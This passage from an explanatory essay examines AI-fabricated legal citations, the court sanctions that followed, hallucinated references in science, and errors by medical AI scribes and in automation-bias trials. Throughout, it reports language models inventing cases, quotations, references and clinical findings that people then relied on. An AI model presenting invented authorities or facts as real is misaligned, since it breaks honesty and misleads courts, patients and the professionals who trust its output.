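Liu and colleagues measured fabrication in general-purpose models by asking eight generations of ChatGPT to draft legal documents from the same 92 prompts. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were fake. The rate fell to 1.23% for a version of GPT-4o from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. At that rate, a brief with 30 citations from GPT-5.1 would contain about two fakes on average. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one fake would be 87% (1 − 0.9343³⁰), and even at the lowest rate it would be 31%. Errors may well cluster in obscure areas of law, in which case most briefs would have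 a lower risk than this and a few would have a much higher one.

The tests don't give a lawyer one current error rate. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) observes that such studies come out slowly, the products change quickly, and each study measures a different task. A firm probably learns more about its own research tool from the direct calibration Goldman described.

### What does the checking cost?

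Suppose a model saves a lawyer six hours in drafting a brief with 30 citations. If the lawyer needs 15 minutes to find, read and check each one, verification takes 7.5 hours, an hour and a half more than the model saved. The lawyer saves time only if each citation takes less than 12 minutes on average. These numbers are illustrative, since a short statute may take two minutes and a long appeal decision an hour. Liu and colleagues cite several cases in which lawyers gave lack of time as their reason for not checking.

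Good tools can change this calculation. If software confirms in half an hour that all 30 cases exist and are still good law, and opens each at the cited page, the reading might take eight minutes per case. The total is then 4.5 hours, which saves the lawyer 1.5 hours. The danger is reading too little around the cited page. The Ninth Circuit's list of common errors, drawn from Magesh and colleagues' study, includes presenting a rejected argument as the court's own ruling. The quoted words may still be on the cited page, so the lawyer has to read further to see whose argument it was.

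Letting software choose which cases the lawyer reads would be riskier, since the GPT-5 system missed about one error in six. Spot checks do not work well either. Lawyers who use software to sort thousands of documents before a trial can tolerate a few mistakes and have established methods of measuring the software's reliability, but a single invented case in a brief can lead to a sanction. A lawyer who checks ten of 30 citations at random will miss a lone fake two times out of three.

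The other objection to the sum, which is largely right, is that lawyers always had to read their cases, so the 7.5 hours are not extra work. A lawyer who used to spend 7.5 hours reading and ten hours writing, and now spends 7.5 hours reading and four writing, still saves six hours. The saving disappears only if the six hours include time once spent reading cases, because the lawyer still has to read them.

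But models also change what lawyers have to read. Lawyers who did their own research normally read a case before deciding to cite it, and already knew many of the cases. Liu and colleagues found that newer models include more citations per document than older ones and draw on less familiar cases. If the model cites 30 cases where the lawyer would have cited 20, the extra ten take 2.5 hours to check and reduce the saving to 3.5 hours. The lawyer can avoid some of this work by deleting citations the argument does not need.

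A much more accurate tool would make the rule harder to justify. If a tool misdescribed only one case in 1,000, a brief with 30 citations would have about a 3% chance of containing an error, and a tired lawyer's reading might not reduce that chance much. If reading served only to catch errors, Opinion 512's approach of checking less when a tool has proved reliable would make sense for court filings too. But the Ninth Circuit judges also wanted lawyers to exercise their own judgement about the argument, which requires knowing the cases. At a hearing, a judge may ask how the facts of a cited case differ from the client's, and a lawyer who has not read the case will struggle to answer.

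## Who else is expected to catch the error?

Suppose the lawyer for the dismissed warehouse worker drafts a brief that cites an invented decision for the familiar point that an employer who fires somebody soon after a complaint may be retaliating. The lawyer should have looked up the decision, but other people usually handle the brief too. A colleague may sign it, a local lawyer may file it, the employer's lawyers will answer it and a judge will rule on it. Each can easily assume that somebody else has checked the citation.

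### Lawyers who sign together

A patent case in Kansas shows how several lawyers can miss the same error. Lexos Media, which was suing Overstock, had six lawyers of record, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026). Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* (2026) describes what most of them did before Lexos filed two briefs in July 2025.

Sandeep Seth asked ChatGPT for case law and put the results into a brief about an expert witness. He meant to check them but never did. His mother and aunt were in the hospital at the time and died soon afterwards. Christopher Joe and Kenneth Kula signed the briefs without reading them. David Cooper, the local lawyer, read them but did not check the citations, though he had found a citation error in an earlier brief in the case. Michael Doell's superiors told him to make limited edits to Seth's work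 and not to review its substance. Doell, Joe and Kula worked at a firm that did not allow AI in drafting briefs, but Seth did not work there.

Judge Julie Robinson accepted that only Seth had used ChatGPT and that the others did not know. She still held that everyone who signed had a "nondelegable duty to conduct a reasonable inquiry" into the law. She fined Seth $5,000, Joe and Kula $3,000 each and Cooper $1,000. Doell would also have found the errors through a reasonable inquiry, but she did not fine him because his superiors had put him in an "untenable position". Under this ruling, co-signers cannot assume that a colleague's citations are sound, even if they trust the colleague's honesty.

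Courts disagree about how much the other lawyers should pay. When choosing a penalty in the New York case *Cassata v Michael Macrina Architect, P.C*, Judge Kevins (2026) attached a 12-page chart of earlier rulings. The table shows her ruling, three from the chart, and the Kansas case.

| Case | Lawyer who drafted the false citations | Other lawyers | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lexos Media*, Kansas, 2026 | $5,000 | $3,000 each for two who signed without reading, $1,000 for local counsel | One whose superiors had limited his review |
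| *Cassata*, New York, 2026 | $1,000 | $1,000 for the supervisor, $8,000 in fees from the firm | Nobody |
| *Mattox*, Oklahoma, 2025 | $3,000 | $2,000 for a lawyer of record who neither drafted nor signed, smaller fines for others, fees from two firms | Nobody listed |
| *Wadsworth*, Wyoming, 2025 | $3,000 | $1,000 each for a co-signer and the local sponsor | Nobody listed |
| *Johnson v. Dunn*, Alabama, 2025 | Public reprimand, removal from the case, referral for discipline | The same for two lawyers of record | Two who did not draft |

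In *Cassata*, the owners of a house that collapsed during building work sued their architect, and a junior associate on the architect's side filed a brief with two invented cases. Her supervisor, Thomas Fleming, said that nothing in his review had suggested a problem. He thought the firm had recently acquired an AI version of Westlaw, but told the court that he did not "really know how to use any AI stuff". Kevins found his inability to use the tool incompatible with proper supervision. Fleming and another senior lawyer had also revised the associate's letter of apology, which admitted "citation inaccuracies" but did not mention that any case was invented.

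### What does local counsel promise?

A lawyer from another state usually needs a court's permission to appear in a single case, and often has to work with a lawyer who already belongs to that court's bar. The local lawyer knows the judge and the local rules, but may see the brief only hours before the deadline. The local lawyer's formal responsibility can be much larger than this role suggests. In one case before the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, the local lawyer swore to remain responsible for the visiting lawyer's conduct and filings.

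A Delaware magistrate judge took a more lenient view of this role than Robinson did. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

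The local lawyer in Delaware had the same duty as the others but was not fined. His candour is a good reason for leniency, since courts want lawyers to admit mistakes. The brief's late delivery is a weaker reason, because if judges routinely accepted it, a local lawyer would be safer receiving a brief an hour before the deadline than a week before. Cooper in Kansas had read the briefs and had already caught one mistake in the case, so he had less excuse for not looking up the citations.

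### Why four signatures can be worse than one

Extra signatures protect a court only if the signers check the citations. Suppose a lawyer who signs alone checks them in nine briefs out of ten. If four lawyers each did the same, and decided independently, only one brief in 10,000 would go unchecked (0.1⁴). But each of the four knows that three others are signing, and so has less reason to check. If each checks only 44% of the time, about one brief in ten goes unchecked (0.56⁴ ≈ 0.1), the same as with a single signer. If they check less often than that, more briefs go unchecked than when one lawyer signed alone.

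Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that each lawyer decides independently whether to check. Co-signers face the same deadline and often trust the same colleague, so they tend to skip the check on the same briefs. In the Kansas case, all the signers relied on Seth's research, which he had not checked. Like a second expert, a co-signer helps only if they can reach a different answer, and one who reads the brief for style has seen only the text that the drafter saw.

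Fining each signer separately gives each of them a personal reason to check, but it wastes effort if four lawyers then read the same 30 cases. A firm could instead require one named lawyer to read them and record having done so, and the others could confirm the record before signing. Robinson's ruling suggests that judges might not accept this as an inquiry by each signer. The arrangement would still have caught Seth's errors, because somebody would have had to open the cases.

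### Must the other side check?

When a worker's brief cites an invented decision, the employer's lawyers have the best motive to find it, since exposing it could win them the argument and perhaps their fees. In *Leiske*, the other side's reply exposed the false citations in five days. In *Cassata*, the owners' lawyers found two invented cases and an invented quotation in the architect's brief. The only other place they could find the quotation was an earlier brief from an unrelated lawsuit. A different New York judge had criticised its author ten months before for citing non-existent cases.

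The associate said that she had copied the earlier brief from Westlaw and had not used AI. Kevins was not convinced, but held that the conduct deserved a penalty either way. The firm had to pay $8,000 to the lawyers who exposed the errors. If the associate's account was true, a brief that one judge had already condemned was still available to copy, and her firm's AI policy did not cover that situation.

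Opponents are less likely to notice a fake case that supports a point nobody disputes. In *Ader v. Ader*, a 2025 ruling that Kevins quotes, a New York judge wrote that lawyers and courts often "would have no reason to doubt that the case exists". The invented retaliation decision in the worker's brief would be one of these, because the employer's lawyers know the rule is right and would rather spend their time arguing that the worker was often late.

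Some judges now expect lawyers to check their opponents' citations. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps* traces the trend to *Noland*, the 2025 California appeal. The court found the appeal frivolous and imposed a $10,000 fine on the lawyer who had filed fabricated citations, but refused to award the other side its fees. The winning lawyers had not reported the fakes and apparently learned of them only from the court. Two months later, in *Nuvola v. Wright*, a Minnesota judge called it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked his opponent's citations. The judge wrote that the court "should not be left as the last line of defense", but did not sanction the lawyer because his own citations were real.

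Thomas Wilkinson, who sits on the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told ABA Journal that sanctioning lawyers whose own filings are accurate would be "somewhat of a slippery slope". The rules on false statements apply to lawyers who make them, and a lawyer who overlooks an opponent's fake case has not made a false statement. Wilkinson said that in the past, lawyers might have checked an opponent's citation only if it looked odd or supported more than a routine point. April Dawson, a law school dean who tracks these rulings, bases the duty to check an opponent's citations on what lawyers owe their own clients. Lawyers have to answer the arguments against their clients, and a lawyer who reads the cases behind those arguments will notice when one does not exist.

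Dawson's argument is persuasive for cases that matter to the outcome, but weaker for routine points, where careful reading does little for the client. Reading every case in an opponent's brief could take a full day, and the client would pay for a check that the other side owed the court. Looking up whether each case exists takes far less time. The Minnesota judge asked for only a "basic cite-check", which is a reasonable limit. It would miss most misrepresented authorities, but an opponent already has reason to read the ones on contested points.

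When other lawyers fail to catch the error, courts have so far mostly criticised them or withheld fees. Withholding fees gives lawyers an incentive to check without creating a new offence, but it can leave an innocent client with the bill for a frivolous appeal.

Opposing lawyers are unlikely to catch an error if they rely on AI in the same way. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a fee dispute between a lawyer and a Mississippi city, both sides filed briefs with invented citations. The law firm Steptoe reports that Judge Sharion Aycock removed all four lawyers from the case on June 8, 2026, citing a "practice of blindly relying on technology". She also barred the two out-of-state lawyers from appearing in her federal district for two years. Each side also had a local lawyer, so four people could have looked up the cases.

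Opposing sides can share responsibility for one document. In *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc*, Judge Choe-Groves dealt with a joint brief on the meaning of a patent's terms. After filing, the plaintiff's lawyer disclosed that the brief contained multiple errors from his use of AI.

### When a judge adopts the citation

Judges cannot research every case themselves, so they have always relied on lawyers to describe the law honestly. They also often adopt text that a lawyer has drafted, such as a proposed order. If nobody catches a false citation in that text, it can end up in the court's own ruling.

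In a California dispute over a dog, Joan Pablo Torres Campos sued his former partner, Leslie Ann Munoz, for shared custody and visits. Munoz's lawyer had cited two fake cases in a letter refusing the request, and Torres's lawyer replied without noticing they were fake. According to ABA Journal, Torres's lawyer then drafted a proposed order that cited both cases as real, and the trial judge adopted it.

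Torres appealed, and in March 2026 the appeals court agreed that the trial judge was wrong to rely on the fake cases. But it held that Torres had lost the right to complain, because his own lawyer had put them in the proposed order and never objected. ABA Journal presents the ruling as a stricter penalty for failing to catch an opponent's fakes, but Torres's lawyer had also repeated them to the judge in her own document. Her conduct was closer to Seth's than to that of the lawyer in *Nuvola*. Torres bore the consequence, though he had even less opportunity than the lawyers or the judge to know that the cases were invented.

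A false citation in a ruling is harder to correct than one in a brief. Rule 11 lets a judge sanction lawyers and their clients, but it doesn't let either side sanction the judge. Correcting a ruling usually requires an appeal or a request to the same judge, and in the dog case the party who appealed had already lost the point. Lawyers in later cases can also cite a ruling with more confidence than an opponent's brief. They have good reason to trust that a judge issued it, but they still have a duty to their own court to check the decisions it relies on.

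### An official decision with no opponent

A decision to prosecute can rest on a false citation for months before anyone outside the prosecutor's office sees it. In April 2026, a senior lawyer at England's Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) reviewed the prosecution of a boy for an offence he allegedly committed at 11. Her written reasons for continuing cited *R v J*, a 2024 decision that does not exist, three times. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) reports that a Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed her decision six days later. The boy's lawyers received the written reasons only on October 7 and found the error within about a week.

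The prosecutor then said that she had meant *R v JTB*, a real decision from 2009. It had a similar name, like Sethi's substitutes in *Lnu*, but the boy's lawyers argued that it did not contain the principles she had taken from *R v J*. The High Court judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". They nevertheless held that the error made no difference to the challenge, as Rose (2026) recounts in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*. The boy's lawyer accepted that several of the principles were uncontroversial, and the judges found the others legally sound.

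That reasoning answers whether the decision was lawful, which the boy's lawyers had to ask. It doesn't explain how the case got into the record, and the judges did not announce any action against the prosecutor. American judges in sanctions cases have refused to excuse a fake case even when the legal point was right, but they were judging the lawyer's conduct.

The judgment does not mention AI. Bot Mutiny reports that the Guardian understood the case to have come from an AI summary in an internet search. The CPS said only that the error came from legal research on the internet, and that its policy bars the use of AI for legal decisions. Someone who follows such a policy can still see AI text at the top of search results. This was the second known instance at the CPS. Earlier in the year it had admitted citing hallucinated cases in an extradition appeal, though they were discovered before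 the hearing.

The Chief Crown Prosecutor's confirmation was in effect a second signature, but it did not expose the error. The boy's lawyers, who had a reason to look, found it after the prosecutor's written reasons were disclosed to them. They might never have seen those reasons if they had not challenged the decision.

### Do reviewers in science do better?

Several people also handle each scientific paper, and researchers can count the errors they miss. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three collections of preprints (papers posted before journal review) and a sample of journal articles from PubMed Central.

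Zhao and colleagues searched for each cited title in large databases and then in Google Scholar. Some real references fail this search because they are oddly formatted or their sources are obscure, but the share that failed was stable until late 2022. The researchers counted any excess above that level as hallucinated. This method estimates the total number of fake references but does not prove that any particular one is fake. By August 2025 the excess ranged from 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, which covers biology, to 1.91% on SSRN, which covers law and the social sciences. If the trend continued to December, the four collections studied would have gained 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025.

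Moderators and journal reviewers stopped only a minority of hallucinated citations. An estimated 78.8% of non-existent citations got past the moderators at arXiv, a large preprint server. Zhao and colleagues also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints into journals and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions. ArXiv's moderators do not aim to check reference lists, and journal reviewers usually focus on the argument and the evidence. Even reviewers who specialise in language technology miss some. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found that nearly 300 papers from the field's leading conferences in 2024 and 2025 each contained at least one hallucinated citation.

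Papers by larger teams had much lower rates of hallucinated references than papers by one author or a few. The additional authors may have checked the references, or someone on a large team may have known the literature well enough to notice a strange title. But larger teams may also differ in other ways. Authors who cited hallucinated sources had published far less before 2023 than authors of comparable papers, so experience could explain part of the difference. The result is a reason to expect some benefit from co-authors who know the field, but it doesn't show that adding an author who hasn't read the paper helps.

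Adding a language model as another reviewer might not help. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models and found that they judged whether citations were valid with an average accuracy of 38%, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Newer models may do better, but searching a reliable database is a more direct way to check whether a source exists.

Those databases are becoming less reliable too. Zhao and colleagues found that Google Scholar contains a growing number of references to publications that do not exist but that other papers already cite. A careful author who searches for one of these titles will find an entry and may conclude that the paper exists, unless they try to open it.

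Zhao and colleagues expect hallucinated content to be even more common in legal filings and clinical notes, because those fields lack comparable ways to check it. That is doubtful for case law, since American court decisions are well indexed and opponents can earn fees by exposing a fake case. It is more plausible for clinical notes, which have no such index and usually no opponent looking for errors.

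## Why have so few doctors been disciplined?

Regulators have received very few complaints about clinicians' use of AI. According to HSJ (2026), a health service trade journal, the General Medical Council (GMC), which licenses doctors in the UK, received eight in 2025, each about a different doctor. It received six more, about five doctors, in the first half of 2026. The GMC closed six of the 2025 complaints at triage, where it decides whether to investigate. It investigated the other two and had closed one of them by July. The Nursing and Midwifery Council received four referrals in 2025 and one in the first half of 2026, and has taken one of the five to a full investigation.

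The General Medical Council's *Fitness to Practise Annual Statistics Report 2025* (2026) counts 13,465 triage decisions about doctors in 2025, on concerns of every kind. The eight AI complaints were therefore about one in 1,700. The GMC investigated 7% of all concerns and two of the eight about AI, but eight is too few for a meaningful comparison.

No medical board in the United States, Canada or Australia appears to have publicly disciplined a doctor for relying on a language model. Unreported cases may exist, because each board publishes its own decisions and many boards close minor complaints with a private letter.

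The best-documented Australian case is an employment dispute. In *Registrar nearly loses trainee position over use of AI*, Baird describes a trainee general practitioner who used an AI scribe (software that drafts a note from a recording of the visit) and polished referral letters with ChatGPT. The practice found out only because the trainee had filed a letter in the wrong patient's record and asked how to correct it. Weeks before the trainee's final exams, the practice threatened to dismiss the trainee for entering patients' details into a public tool. But nobody had told the trainee directly that the practice banned AI. Avant, the insurer where Baird works, helped settle the dispute, and the practice now allows certain scribes.

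### What do medical regulators require?

Medical regulators have mostly applied their existing standards to AI. The General Medical Council's *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies* makes doctors responsible for the decisions they take when using AI and advises them to discuss its uncertainties and limitations with patients. Doctors must also report incidents in which software puts a patient at risk. The people who create, test and update a tool remain responsible for that work.

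Newer guidance is similar. The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence in patient care*, published in March 2026, adds that doctors should satisfy themselves that a tool is safe and suitable for the patient. The North Carolina Medical Board's *Documentation* (2018, amended in January 2026) is stricter about notes, requiring doctors to ensure that the transcription is accurate, particularly when AI helped to produce it. Like Florida's rule on citations, this wording makes no exception for an error that a careful reader missed.

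The Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the UK's health regulators, says in *Artificial intelligence* (2026), an April workshop report, that British clinicians who use AI have limited guidance. This probably explains little of why fewer doctors than lawyers have been disciplined, since courts have also punished lawyers mostly under duties that predate language models. But the Ninth Circuit told lawyers to read every case they cite, while the GMC does not specify how much of a draft note a doctor must check.

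The threshold for discipline probably matters more. When the GMC assesses a concern, it considers whether the doctor repeated the behaviour, what the working conditions were, and whether the doctor has shown insight and put things right, according to the Clinical Services Journal's *New GMC guidance on handling of fitness to practise concerns*. Over 90% of the cases that reached a tribunal in 2025 involved misconduct, a criminal conviction or both. A doctor who signed one careless note and promptly corrected it would be unlikely to reach a tribunal, whereas a judge can fine a lawyer for a single brief.

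### How often do AI scribes get a note wrong?

AI-written notes appear to contain errors too often for accuracy to explain the low number of complaints. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations, none with a real patient, through three commercial scribes. One AI model searched the resulting 565 notes for possible errors, and two models then tried to refute each important one. An error counted if neither could refute it, or if they disagreed and a third model upheld it. At least one such error appeared in 31.3% of the notes. A physician on the research team checked 21 of the confirmed errors blind and agreed with 20, and an outside clinician agreed with all 12 in a separate sample.

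Two of the three products recorded physical examinations in their notes on telephone consultations. In one call, the doctor said that an examination was impossible, but the note described the patient's rash under the heading for physical examination. Other errors often involved allergies and medication.

The headline figure depends heavily on what counts as an error. Fox and colleagues re-reviewed a fifth of the notes with the same model but told it to accept suspected errors more readily. The share of suspected errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error. The scribes also had no access to patient records, which would normally supply names and dates. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the headline figure to 24.8%. Fox works at Composo, a company that evaluates AI systems, and so has a commercial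 interest in the problem.

In a pilot at the University of California, Davis, 31 doctors assessed AI-drafted notes about their own patients. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports their ratings of 356 drafts from July and August 2024, most of which they reviewed on the day of the visit. The doctors found omissions in 18% of drafts, close to the 15.4% that Fox and colleagues found, and invented content in 11.5%. In 5.3%, the doctors found an error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected. One draft included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the doctor's plan, and another wrongly recorded that a patient had diabetes. The doctors were volunteers, and the software is now more than two years old.

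The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) gives results for the 20 scribes the province approved. Each vendor processed the same two simulated recordings. Nine scribes invented information, 12 recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, and 17 left out important details about the patient's mental health. The results might have been worse under supervision, because the vendors produced the notes offline and could have run the recordings several times. Accuracy made up only 4% of a vendor's score, and a vendor could have scored zero on it and still won approval. Physicians objected to the report, according to JMIR. Two recordings are too few to estimate how often any one product fails.

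Doctors make mistakes in their own notes too, and studies comparing their notes with AI notes conflict. HealthDay's *Lower quality scores seen for AI versus human generated visit notes* (2026) covers a study in which 11 AI scribes scored below 18 human note-takers on five standard cases. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes and found that the AI notes scored higher overall but slightly lower on accuracy. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study that found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and in 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits.

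All these studies assessed drafts, and doctors correct some of the errors before signing. *For the record*, a review published in September 2026, cites evidence that human review of notes dictated to speech-recognition software cut the share with a clinically significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%, about an eightfold reduction. If review worked equally well on the Davis drafts, the share with a potentially serious error would fall from 5.3% to about 0.65%. The 31 doctors produced 7,545 notes in two months, so about 49 of those notes would still contain such an error. Review may well be less effective on AI drafts, which read fluently and contain no sign of what was left out.

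### Why is a false note harder to find than a false citation?

Anyone can look up a cited case, even years after a lawyer files the brief, but checking a clinical note requires knowing what happened in the consultation. Unless a recording survives, usually only the doctor and the patient know that, and both have to rely on memory. Members of the public raised 80% of the concerns in the GMC's 2025 count, and employers raised only 190. The GMC therefore depends largely on patients to report errors in notes that many of them never read. Some patients may not know what a scribe does, a problem that the patient group Healthwatch England raised in July (Pickover, 2026, *Patients voice concern over GP AI transcription tools*).

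Even someone who reads the note may have no reason to doubt it. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch draft in which the drug pantoprazole became "plantenzorg" (plant care), an error a colleague would notice at once. But after a patient talked about past cancer treatment, another draft advised the patient to continue chemotherapy, and a reader who had not been in the room could easily have believed it.

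Medicine also lacks an opposing party with a reason to check a professional's work. Most of the decisions in Charlotin's database are court rulings, which have no direct equivalent in medicine, and in several of the lawyers' disciplinary cases a judge had already found the fake citations. Clinicians' documents get similar scrutiny when they become evidence. The Australian Physiotherapy Association's *AI and accountability in physiotherapy* describes a disabled woman who sought to increase her $202,000 package of public support. Two physiotherapists had used AI to help draft reports for her case. The tribunal found factual errors, including a statement that she lived in a rural area when she lived in suburban Perth, and the physiotherapists could not adequately explain some of their conclusions. The tribunal rejected her claim partly for these reasons. The same mistakes might never have been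 noticed in an ordinary treatment note.

Health insurers check clinical notes mainly to see whether they support the bill. An invented chest examination makes the bill look better supported, so these audits can easily miss it.

Bad clinical advice is harder still to recognise as an AI error. Suppose a doctor asks OpenEvidence about an unfamiliar condition, follows its suggestion, and the treatment goes badly. The record may show only which treatment the doctor chose, and another competent doctor might have chosen the same one without AI. A patient who complains will probably complain about the treatment, so the complaint won't be counted as one about AI.

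A rough calculation suggests that the GMC's count of eight complaints could miss many cases. In an older survey of nearly 1,000 doctors that the GMC supported, 29% had used some form of AI in the past year. If those doctors attracted concerns at the average rate, about 3,900 of the 13,465 concerns in 2025 were about doctors who used AI. If AI contributed to just 1% of those, there would be 39 cases, nearly five times the GMC's count. Nobody knows the real share. Even the doctors involved may not always know whether AI contributed, since many of those interviewed after the survey were unsure which of their tools counted as AI.

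### Why might complaints come late, or never?

Harm from a false note may appear long after the visit and in another clinician's care. *AI Scribe Safety* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) gives the example of a scribe that leaves out a patient's breathlessness, so the next clinician never learns that the patient mentioned it. A wrong dose can pass into the next medication list, and other AI tools may later summarise the record that contains it. By the time the patient falls ill, the original mistake may be hard to identify. The Professional Standards Authority wants incident reports to distinguish, where possible, product faults from user mistakes.

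Licensing bodies can act without proof of harm, but patients who have suffered no obvious harm have little reason to complain. Patients who have been harmed are unlikely to complain about the note if they cannot connect the harm to it.

Discipline also takes time. The North Carolina Medical Board's *Adverse Actions Report* (2025) includes a case that began with a patient's complaint in 2022 and ended in board action on October 31, 2025. The case did not involve AI, though the board's concerns included records the doctor had copied from one note to another. Much clinical use of language models began only in the past two or three years, and at that pace a complaint from 2025 would lead to action in 2028.

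Slow investigations can explain why boards have made so few decisions, but not why so few people have complained. Complaints may be few because patients need longer to discover an error. The GMC received six complaints in the first half of 2026, and at that rate it would receive 12 over the full year, 50% more than in 2025. With numbers this small, the increase could be chance. It could also reflect a general rise in complaints, since the GMC's total for concerns of all kinds had already risen by 25% in 2025.

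### Does AI do less harm in medicine?

Doctors' use of AI may also cause less harm than lawyers' use. A doctor reviewing a note has normally just seen the patient, whereas some of the sanctioned lawyers had never read the cases they cited. Many errors in notes are also minor. In the Davis pilot, doctors rated 119 of 142 errors as mild or moderate. A small mistake in a note may never affect treatment, but a fake case can bring a fine even if the legal point is right. More lawyers than doctors could therefore face punishment even if both professions made the same number of mistakes.

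Scribes may also prevent some harm, because a doctor who is not typing may notice more. A geriatrician told JMIR that using one let him make eye contact with patients and show that he was listening. Better attention does not, however, correct a wrong dose in the note.

The case for lower harm is weaker when doctors ask AI for clinical advice, especially outside their own specialty. A doctor who has just seen the patient can recognise an invented symptom, but may not know whether an unfamiliar treatment is right. Studies of AI scribes don't measure errors in clinical advice.

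### What evidence would separate these explanations?

Sorin and Klang propose tracking errors from the visit through the AI's draft note and the signed note to the patient's later care. This would show how many errors doctors catch and whether the rest affect patients. The study would need recordings of the visits, because the note alone doesn't show what was left out.

| What researchers could do | Result that would suggest hidden errors | Result that would suggest less harm |
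|---|---|---|
| Compare a random sample of signed notes with recordings, then follow the patients | Serious errors remain and change later treatment | Doctors correct nearly all serious errors |
| Reopen a sample of ordinary complaints and ask whether the doctor used AI | AI contributed to many of them | AI seldom contributed |
| Compare AI-assisted notes from lawsuits or benefit hearings with similar notes that nobody challenged | Both groups contain many errors, but people found them only in the challenged notes | Both groups contain few serious errors |
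| Count complaints by the date of the visit for several years | Complaints about visits in 2025 keep arriving | The count stays low |

The last comparison mainly tests whether few doctors have been disciplined because discipline takes time. If the number is still low after several years, that could be because patients never discovered the errors, so the result would need to be read alongside the study of signed notes.

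The measured error rates strongly suggest that doctors have had more than a few AI errors to correct. They do not show how many patients have been harmed, because most of the studies stop before the doctor signs off. Regulators could start on the second comparison with complaints they already hold, by asking the doctor in each clinical case whether AI contributed to the note or the decision.

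## What happens to expert judgement when the model answers first?

Doctors who use AI may not be able to tell how much it contributed to a decision, because seeing its suggestion can change what they look for next. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence, or to stop looking because it raised no alarm. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described it in aviation and later found it among clinicians who used decision software.

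Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, somebody acts on a wrong suggestion. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of software that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the false diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary drugs in a tenth. In an error of omission, somebody misses a problem that the software did not flag. If a model lists five possible causes of a cough and leaves out the right one, a doctor who assumes the list is complete may never order the test that would find it.

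Listing possible diagnoses is a common use of language models. Of the 17 German trainees whom Dreher and colleagues interviewed, 14 used models as a source of ideas, such as diagnoses they had not considered. But models may be weak at this task. In 2025, researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, tested 21 models on 29 standard cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that all of them reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but did poorly at listing the possibilities. The evidence conflicts, however, because Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), which covers a different study, describes this as a weakness of earlier models.

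### Doctors who improved and were also misled

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested how doctors respond to a model that cites its sources. Their assistant, CORA, searched skin disease guidelines and a textbook, then gave an answer and the passages it had used. The 46 participants worked in dermatology in 21 countries, and 20 had at least ten years' experience after residency. For each of 16 multiple-choice questions, they chose an answer alone, saw CORA's answer, judged whether each cited passage supported it, and could then change their own answer.

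After seeing CORA's answers, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones, raising their accuracy across 736 decisions from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved and one got worse.

Whether the physicians followed CORA depended heavily on what they thought of the citations. The table covers the 219 decisions in which either CORA or the physician's first answer was right, but not both.

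| Who was right at first | Physician thought a citation supported CORA | Physician thought none did |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 93 of 121 physicians' final answers were right | 17 of 50 were right |
| The physician | 8 of 23 were right | 23 of 25 were right |

When CORA was wrong, physicians who had the right answer nearly always kept it if the citations looked irrelevant, but they gave it up in 15 of 23 cases where a citation seemed to support the wrong answer. A cited passage can discuss the right disease and drug without establishing the answer, and the physicians did not reliably notice when this happened.

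Physicians were still sensible, on average, to trust the citations. CORA answered 92.9% of questions correctly when most of the physicians who rated them found a supporting passage, and 65.8% of the rest. But that trust left physicians poorly protected against wrong answers that looked well sourced.

Lawyers may be just as vulnerable to misrepresented authorities. Their one advantage is that they can open the whole decision, whereas the physicians saw extracts with the relevant sentences highlighted. A lawyer who reads only the passage the software displays gives up that advantage.

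The 23 cases in which a citation seemed to support a wrong answer are too few to estimate a precise rate. Chanda and colleagues also did not vary the citations, so physicians who doubted their own answers may have been more likely both to see a citation as supportive and to switch answers. Everyone considered each question twice, and the second look might have corrected some mistakes without any AI.

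### What planted errors do

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations, and the other half a version with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Consulting the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

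The physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnoses, the evidence they gave and the next steps they proposed. Those who received the flawed version scored 73.3%, and the difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. These scores average all six cases, and both groups received sound advice on three of them. If the groups did equally well on those three, the flawed advice lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points.

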